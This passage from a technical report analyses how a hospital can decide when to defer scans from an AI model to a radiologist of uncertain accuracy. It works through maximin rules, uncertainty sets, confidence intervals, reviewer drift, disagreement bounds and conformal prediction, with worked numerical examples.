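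Some experimenting is unavoidable if cases are the only source of information. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) proves this with the roles reversed, for a system that doesn't know how accurate its own model is at each level of confidence. Any algorithm that performs efficiently in all situations must keep collecting human labels at every level, even where the best rule would always trust the model. The number of labels it needs grows like log T, where T is the number of cases, so it doubles between a thousand cases and a million. The proof compares the actual situation with one where the model is slightly too inaccurate to trust at one level and everything else is the same. Only labels at that level can distinguish the two. By the same reasoning, a system that is unsure of its reviewer would have to keep deferring a few cases that it would ideally decide itself.

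Test cases are a safer source of information about a reviewer. When a radiologist reads archived scans with known outcomes, as Tailor and colleagues suggest, the hospital learns how accurate that person is without putting a patient at risk. But this takes the radiologist's time, and people may read test scans more carefully than routine ones.

### Starting from the worst-case rule

A designer can combine the two approaches by starting with the maximin rule and shrinking the uncertainty set as answers come in. In an example made up for this report, which uses the same rectangular set as before, the model is 80% accurate on each kind of scan, and a new radiologist's accuracy on each could be anywhere from 70% to 95%. The maximin rule therefore defers no scans at first. The radiologist is actually right on 95% of dense scans and 70% of fatty ones.

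The hospital has the radiologist read 40 archived scans of each kind and checks the answers after 20 and after 40. At each check, it calculates a lower confidence limit on the radiologist's accuracy for each kind of scan, and it starts deferring that kind only if the limit is above 80%. If each of the four limits has at most a 1.25% chance of being too high, the chance of wrongly deferring either kind is at most 5%.

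| Archived scans read | Dense: right answers | Dense: lower limit | Fatty: right answers | Fatty: lower limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70% | – | 70% | Defer nothing |
| 20 of each | 19 | 72% | 14 | 70% | Defer nothing |
| 40 of each | 38 | 81% | 28 | 70% | Defer dense scans |

The answers on fatty scans are consistent with an accuracy well below 70%, so the original limit stays. After the second check, team accuracy rises from 80% to 87.5%. A rule that used the observed averages would have made the same change after 20 scans, but it would also have started deferring to many radiologists who had been lucky. A radiologist who is right on 75% of dense scans has about a 23% chance of getting at least 17 out of 20 right.

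If the archive is unsuitable, the hospital can avoid the trap by deferring a random 5% of its scans instead. The loss of accuracy is small and known. If the radiologist turns out to be right on only 70% of both kinds of scan, team accuracy falls by half a point, to 79.5%, while the hospital collects the answers.

The limits describe the radiologist's accuracy at the time of the test. If the hospital believes that accuracy could fall by up to three points before the next test, it has to subtract three points from the limits. The limit for dense scans then drops to 78%, and those scans go back to the model until a longer test raises the limit.

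## Choosing the uncertainty set: how its size and shape cost accuracy

A hospital that tests a radiologist gets an estimate of their accuracy with a margin of error. The wider the margin, the more scans a maximin rule leaves to the model.

### How many reviews a cautious rule needs

Suppose the model is right on 80% of scans and the radiologist on 90%, so that deferring every scan would raise team accuracy by 10 points. The hospital doesn't know the second figure, so it has the radiologist read n scans with known outcomes. A common way to turn the share of right answers, p̂, into a range is the Wilson interval. It contains every accuracy h for which

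|p̂ − h| ≤ z √(h(1 − h) / n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

If the radiologist gets 18 of 20 scans right, the interval runs from 69.9% to 97.2%. With this interval as the uncertainty set, the maximin rule never defers, so the team gives up the 10 points. If the radiologist gets 90 of 100 right, the interval runs from 82.6% to 94.5%, and the rule defers every scan.

The lower end of the interval is above the model's accuracy a when

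n > z² a(1 − a) / (p̂ − a)²

This takes 62 reviews for an observed lead of 10 points, 246 for a lead of 5 points and 1,537 for a lead of 2 points. A hospital will therefore rarely have enough data to defer to a radiologist who is only slightly better than the model, but it loses little by not deferring.

On a 20-scan test, only a perfect score puts the whole interval for a radiologist's accuracy above 80%, and a radiologist who is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting one. On a 100-scan test, 88 right answers are enough, and the same radiologist has an 80% chance of getting at least that many.

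The shape of the set matters once the rule distinguishes between kinds of scan. Suppose the 100 test scans divide evenly into five kinds, and the radiologist gets 18 of 20 right on each. A separate interval for each kind starts at 69.9%, below the model's accuracy of 80% on every kind, so the maximin rule never defers. To be 95% sure of all five lower limits at once, the hospital would need wider intervals, starting at about 62%.

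Yet the same 100 answers give a lower limit of 82.6% on the radiologist's overall accuracy. If the hospital adds that limit to the set, the rule defers everything again, as a floor on overall accuracy restored deferral in the rectangle of radiologists. The limit holds only if the five kinds are as common in practice as in the test.

### A budget for bad luck

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed another way to exclude the corner where everything goes wrong at once. Their budget set, which Sturt describes as one of the most widely studied for problems such as finding the shortest route, limits how many unknowns can be at their worst together. For deferral, let ĥ_j be the estimated accuracy on kind j and d_j the largest plausible shortfall. The set contains every profile with

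h_j = ĥ_j − d_j z_j, where 0 ≤ z_j ≤ 1 and Σ_j z_j ≤ b

At b = 0 the designer trusts the estimates completely. When b equals the number of kinds, the set is rectangular.

This example again uses the five equally common kinds of scan, with an estimated reviewer accuracy of 90% on each and a possible shortfall of 20 points. The table gives the team accuracy, in per cent, that each of three rules guarantees.

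| Kinds that can be at their worst (b) | Defer one kind | Defer three kinds | Defer all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 86 | 90 |
| 1 | 78 | 82 | 86 |
| 2 | 78 | 78 | 82 |
| 3 | 78 | 74 | 78 |
| 5 | 78 | 74 | 70 |

The maximin rule defers every scan when the budget b is below 2.5 and none when it is above 2.5. With a budget of 1, deferring only one kind of scan is worse than not deferring, because the radiologist may be weak on that kind. Deferring all five kinds is safe, because the gains on four outweigh the loss on the fifth. The designer therefore can't decide about each kind of scan separately, as they could with a rectangular set.

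Finding the rule is still easy. With p_j for the share of scans of kind j, the worst profile takes away the b largest of the products p_j r_j d_j (for a whole number b), and a linear program can handle this:

maximise Σ_j p_j [a_j + r_j (ĥ_j − a_j)] − b t − Σ_j s_j

subject to t + s_j ≥ p_j r_j d_j, s_j ≥ 0, t ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ r_j ≤ 1

A small budget makes sense for sampling error because the five test results are independent, so all five are unlikely to be 20 points too high. But tiredness or a new scanner could lower all five accuracies together, and the guarantee from a budget of 1 would then be too high. A designer can allow for both sampling error and shared drops by subtracting a common amount from every estimate before applying the budget. In the example, a common drop of 3 points and a budget of 1 would still give a guarantee of 83%.

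### How much real reviewers vary

More reviews shrink the sampling error, but they don't remove differences in accuracy between reviewers or between hours of the day. Estimates of those differences vary widely.

The late-morning decline that Mou and colleagues cite comes from *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020). Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 82.74% between 8 and 10 in the morning, 71.70% between 10 and noon, 81.39% between 2 and 4, and 73.95% between 4 and 6. Time of day had no significant effect on how many of the cancers the radiologists found. The data are 197 assessments by 197 radiologists, so the study compares different people at different hours. They were reading test sets in a workshop, where a third of the cases were cancers. With that mix, an 11-point fall in specificity lowers overall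 accuracy by about 7 points.

Routine screening in Norway shows much smaller differences. *Time of day and mammographic reader performance* (2020) covers 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. False alarms made up 4.4% of all readings and 4.5% at the times of day when they were most common. Specificity rose slightly during the day while sensitivity, the share of cancers found, fell. A third study, *Time of day does not affect radiologists' accuracy in Breast lesion Detection*, found no significant effect on either.

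An allowance for the time of day could therefore be 11 points or less than one point, depending on the study. The Norwegian data look like the better guide because they come from real work. But neither setting exactly matches a deferral system, where the cases the model passes to a reviewer contain more cancers and more difficult scans than routine screening does.

Mou and colleagues' own evidence of drift comes from people labelling small photographs. Nine annotators who had passed the attention checks became less accurate during a session, with accuracy falling by more than 10 points between the first and second halves. The researchers were looking for such declines, so these cases show that accuracy can fall this much but not that it typically does.

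Differences between readers can be larger still. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* reports that 866 radiologists who took mammogram tests had an average specificity of 75.15%, with a standard deviation of 16.79 points, and an average sensitivity of 81.45%, with a standard deviation of 14.86 points. Some of this spread is chance. If a test contained 40 healthy cases, for example, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points in specificity, and real differences would account for a standard deviation of about 15. If the uncertainty set extended two published standard deviations below the mean, its lower bound for specificity would be 42%, and a maximin rule would hardly ever defer to any reader it covered.

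A hospital can narrow the set using facts it already has about its reviewers, such as their reading volume and seniority. Radiologists who read fewer than 20 mammograms a week had an average sensitivity of 75.5%, compared with 85.5% for those who read more than 200. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, found that without AI help, junior residents were right on 75.8% of cases and consultants on 82.3%. If the model is right 80% of the time, a separate set for each grade could allow deferral to consultants only, while a single set for all staff might rule out deferral altogether.

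Knowing which person will review the case helps even more. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested three radiologists on X-rays of children who might have intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides into the next part. The radiologists' specificities were 55%, 87.2% and 89%, and the model's was 81.7%. The two radiologists who scored higher than the model did not do so by a statistically significant margin.

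These studies group cases by the true answer, which nobody knows when a scan arrives. The error profile h(x) depends instead on the scan's appearance, so a hospital can't copy published sensitivities and specificities directly into its uncertainty set.

### Reviewers who see the model's answer

The bowel study also shows that radiologists' accuracy without AI can be a poor guide to their accuracy with it. The weakest radiologist's specificity rose by 37.6 points when the radiologists saw the AI's result. Average effects can be much smaller. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, with a panel of five experts as the reference. The radiologists' accuracy averaged 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, the less accurate ones tended to gain more, so AI help may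 narrow the differences between reviewers a little.

People's use of AI also changes as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at a US health system that introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and 12% in the second. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected about half of the flagged clots and others almost none. These figures don't measure accuracy, because a rejection isn't necessarily an error, but they suggest that a hospital whose reviewers see the model's answer shouldn't build its uncertainty set from the first year's records alone.

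### Bounds from disagreement

Before any outcomes arrive, a hospital can bound the difference in accuracy between a new radiologist and a colleague by having both read the same cases. If they disagree on a share δ of yes-or-no cases, their accuracies differ by at most δ, because whenever they agree they are either both right or both wrong.

In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) studied English breast screening, where two readers independently examined the mammograms of 401,682 women. The readers disagreed about whether to recall the woman in 6.4% of first screenings and 2.8% of later ones. Suppose a hospital knows that an established radiologist is right on 90% of first screenings and that a new colleague disagrees with that radiologist on 6.4%. Apart from sampling error, the colleague's accuracy must then be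 between 83.6% and 96.4%. If the model's accuracy were 80%, a maximin rule could defer to the colleague straight away, because even the colleague's lowest possible accuracy is higher.

The bound is only as reliable as the figure for the established radiologist, because two readers can agree and both be wrong. Of the 1,279 women at first screenings who were diagnosed with cancer by their next screening, neither reader had recalled 461, though some of those cancers may not have been visible yet. Readers also disagreed more often about women with cancer, at a rate of about 10%. Disagreement was highest between two readers who both recalled many women, apparently because they recalled different women. Two readers with similar recall rates can therefore make different errors.

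### Conformal prediction for an uncertain rule

The methods so far put a range around the reviewer's accuracy. Conformal prediction instead gives a set of possible answers for each case. It needs a trained model and n calibration cases with known answers. For each of these, the designer calculates a score, 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. The cut-off is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores run from lowest to highest. For a new case x, the set C(x) contains every answer whose score is at or below the cut-off, and

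Pr[y is in C(x)] ≥ 1 − α

This holds for any model, however poor, if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses these sets for deferral without training a deferral rule. If C(x) contains a single answer, the model decides. Otherwise the system chooses an expert from a pool, using records of which answers each expert tends to confuse. The decision to defer depends only on the model's uncertainty, as in the Dutch screening rule.

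Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, apply the idea to the deferral rule itself, or "rejector". It can return a set or an interval instead of a plain "defer" or "keep", to show when it is unclear who should decide. In an earlier workshop version, they named two ways to use this, abstention and consensus, and reported improvements over the usual method on small photographs. In the 2026 paper, they extend the tests to hate speech and find that the added information leads to safer decisions. A hospital might pass an undecided scan to a second radiologist, or accept an answer only if the model and the reviewer agree. Both options take more staff time, whereas a maximin rule lowers accuracy.

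Conformal sets cover outcomes, so they can't directly replace a range of accuracies. Suppose a designer uses one to predict whether a reviewer will be right, and the reviewer is right on 90 of 100 calibration cases, with no visible pattern in the errors. A 95% set then contains both "right" and "wrong" for every new case, because a set without "wrong" would miss 10% of the time. More data can't change that. A Wilson interval from 1,000 reviews with the same success rate would start at 88%, which is high enough to justify deferring when the model is right on 80% of cases.

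The 95% is also an average over all cases. A set could always be correct on fatty scans and miss 10% of the time on equally common dense ones. If the reviewer gets tired or leaves, the calibration cases are no longer exchangeable with the new ones, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### What a belief about the best result is worth

People often know something useful that they can't turn into a range of accuracies. The cut that Sturt proposes for the local shop rests on such a belief, namely that even the best possible plan would not do very well. Sturt's paper is about optimisation in general and not about deferral. Let f(s, θ) be the result of plan s when the unknown facts are θ, and let U be the uncertainty set. For any number η, the reduced set is

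U_η = {θ in U : f(s′, θ) ≤ η for every plan s′}

The set U_η leaves out every θ under which some plan would have earned more than η. The nominal curve of a plan s plots its worst result over U_η against η. A strong belief corresponds to a low η. As η rises, the worst result falls or stays level until it reaches the worst case over all of U.

In Sturt's shop example, the best past range of products earns $21 per customer, and no new range is certain to beat it. One new range is guaranteed to earn only $20.50. But if the past range is within 30% of the best possible, the new range earns at least $22.10, and if the past range is within 20%, the new one earns at least 10.4% more than it. The new range is certain to earn more whenever the past one is within about 37.8% of the best possible.

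If U is convex and f is convex in θ, the most that such a belief can add to the guarantee is the gap from Sturt's main theorem:

min over θ of max over s of f(s, θ) − max over s of min over θ of f(s, θ)

The proof sets η equal to the first term, the lowest value that leaves the reduced set nonempty. Suppose no plan achieves η against every θ in that set. Then the set has a finite list of members such that no plan achieves η against all of them. Their average is also in the set, so some plan achieves η against the average. By convexity, that plan's results against the listed members average at least η. None can exceed η, so all equal η, which contradicts the assumption.

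In a small example, a shop can stock only one of two products, each priced at 1. A product of attractiveness θ sells with probability θ/(1 + θ). The two attractivenesses sum to 3, and each is at least 1. Either product might have an attractiveness of 1, so the guaranteed expected revenue is 1/2. The more attractive product is always at least 3/2, so a fully informed shop would earn at least 3/5. If the owner believes that neither product would earn more than 3/5, both attractivenesses must be 3/2, and the guarantee rises to 3/5. A weaker belief raises it less. With a ceiling of 0.63, the guarantee is about 0.565.

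The example violates the theorem's convexity condition, but the value of the belief still equals the gap. Tossing a coin to choose between the products would guarantee 7/12 (about 0.583) without any belief. Randomising therefore closes most of the gap to 3/5 here, and it closes the whole gap in deferral when the set of profiles is convex.

The convexity condition can also matter for a short list of reviewers. If the set contains only the two radiologists with opposite strengths, and no mixtures of them, the best rule for either one reaches 87.5% accuracy, while the maximin rule guarantees 82.5%. A belief about the best achievable accuracy doesn't help close this 5-point gap, because that accuracy is the same for both radiologists.

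Beliefs help most when the decision-maker must commit to one plan. Sturt tested this on 20 random road networks with a budget set in which three roads could suffer their full delay. Believing that the fastest route was slower than usual improved the guarantee in 19 of them. On average in those 19, the guaranteed travel time without any belief was 1.39 times the time with the strongest possible belief. Even the weakest such belief helped in six networks. In those six, the delays that slowed the robust route most did not affect a route that is shortest under normal conditions, so a dispatcher who was sure that every route was slow could rule out those delays.

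### Additions that leave the guarantee unchanged

A larger set doesn't always have a lower guarantee. In the headquarters problem of He and colleagues, a local manager wants to invest b more than headquarters would. The best rule has a worst-case loss of a₀², where

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b))

For b = 1/2, the worst-case loss is about 0.166, slightly better than the 3/16 from the simpler random rule. He and colleagues show that the same rule is still optimal when headquarters knows only that the manager's bias is at most 1/2, even if the bias depends on market conditions in an arbitrary way. Adding every milder bias to the set therefore leaves the guarantee unchanged, but raising the upper limit to 0.6 would increase the worst-case loss to about 0.199.

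Under maximin, adding a radiologist who is at least as accurate on every kind of scan as someone already in the uncertainty set changes neither the deferral rule nor its guarantee, but adding one who is worse on even one kind may change both.

Even when the worst-case guarantee stays the same, a robust rule can do much worse than necessary in other cases. In the weakest market, headquarters wants no investment, and an unbiased manager with full freedom would choose none. The robust rule allows no less than about 0.41, so the loss is 0.166 instead of zero. Similarly, a hospital that prepares for a weak radiologist underuses the skill of an excellent one.

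### Too wide or too narrow

The table uses the 20-scan test to show how much accuracy the hospital loses at each degree of caution. The model is right on 80% of scans, and the hospital defers every scan if the lower end of the interval is above 80%. The last two columns give the team's accuracy, in per cent, averaged over all possible test results.

| Interval around the test result | Right answers needed out of 20 | Reviewer truly right 90% of the time | Reviewer truly right 70% of the time |
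|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 88.7 | 78.9 |
| 68% | 18 | 86.8 | 79.6 |
| 90% | 19 | 83.9 | 79.9 |
| 95% | 20 | 81.2 | 80.0 |

Compared with using no interval, the 95% interval lowers accuracy by 7.5 points with the good reviewer and raises it by 1.1 points with the weak one. It gives higher average accuracy only if weak reviewers outnumber good ones by more than about seven to one. A hospital where the two are equally common would prefer the interval only if it cared more than about seven times as much about a point lost as about a point gained.

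Some hospitals might reasonably do so, for instance if falling below the present standard of care would end the programme. They can also lose less accuracy to caution by testing the reviewer on more scans. With 100 scans, the 95% interval lowers accuracy by only about 2 points with the good reviewer.

A narrow set can give false assurance even when the statistics are correct, because the 95% confidence level applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose a radiologist whose true accuracy early in the morning is 90% reads 90 of 100 scans correctly at that time, and the hospital announces a guarantee of 82.6%. If the radiologist's accuracy drops to 79% later in the morning, the team's accuracy falls below both the guarantee and the model's accuracy.

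If we subtract 11 points from the lower limit to allow for the decline, as in the example with archived scans, the limit falls to 71.6% and the maximin rule never defers. If half of the scans arrive in each period, the team's accuracy stays at 80%, while deferring every scan would have averaged 84.5%. The allowance prevents a 1-point loss late in the morning but gives up a 10-point gain earlier.

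A separate set for each period would be better, since the hospital always knows the time. The rule would then defer early in the morning and not later, for an average of 85%. This requires a separate test in each period, and the late-morning test has to follow a normal morning's work, because a rested radiologist's answers wouldn't reveal the decline.
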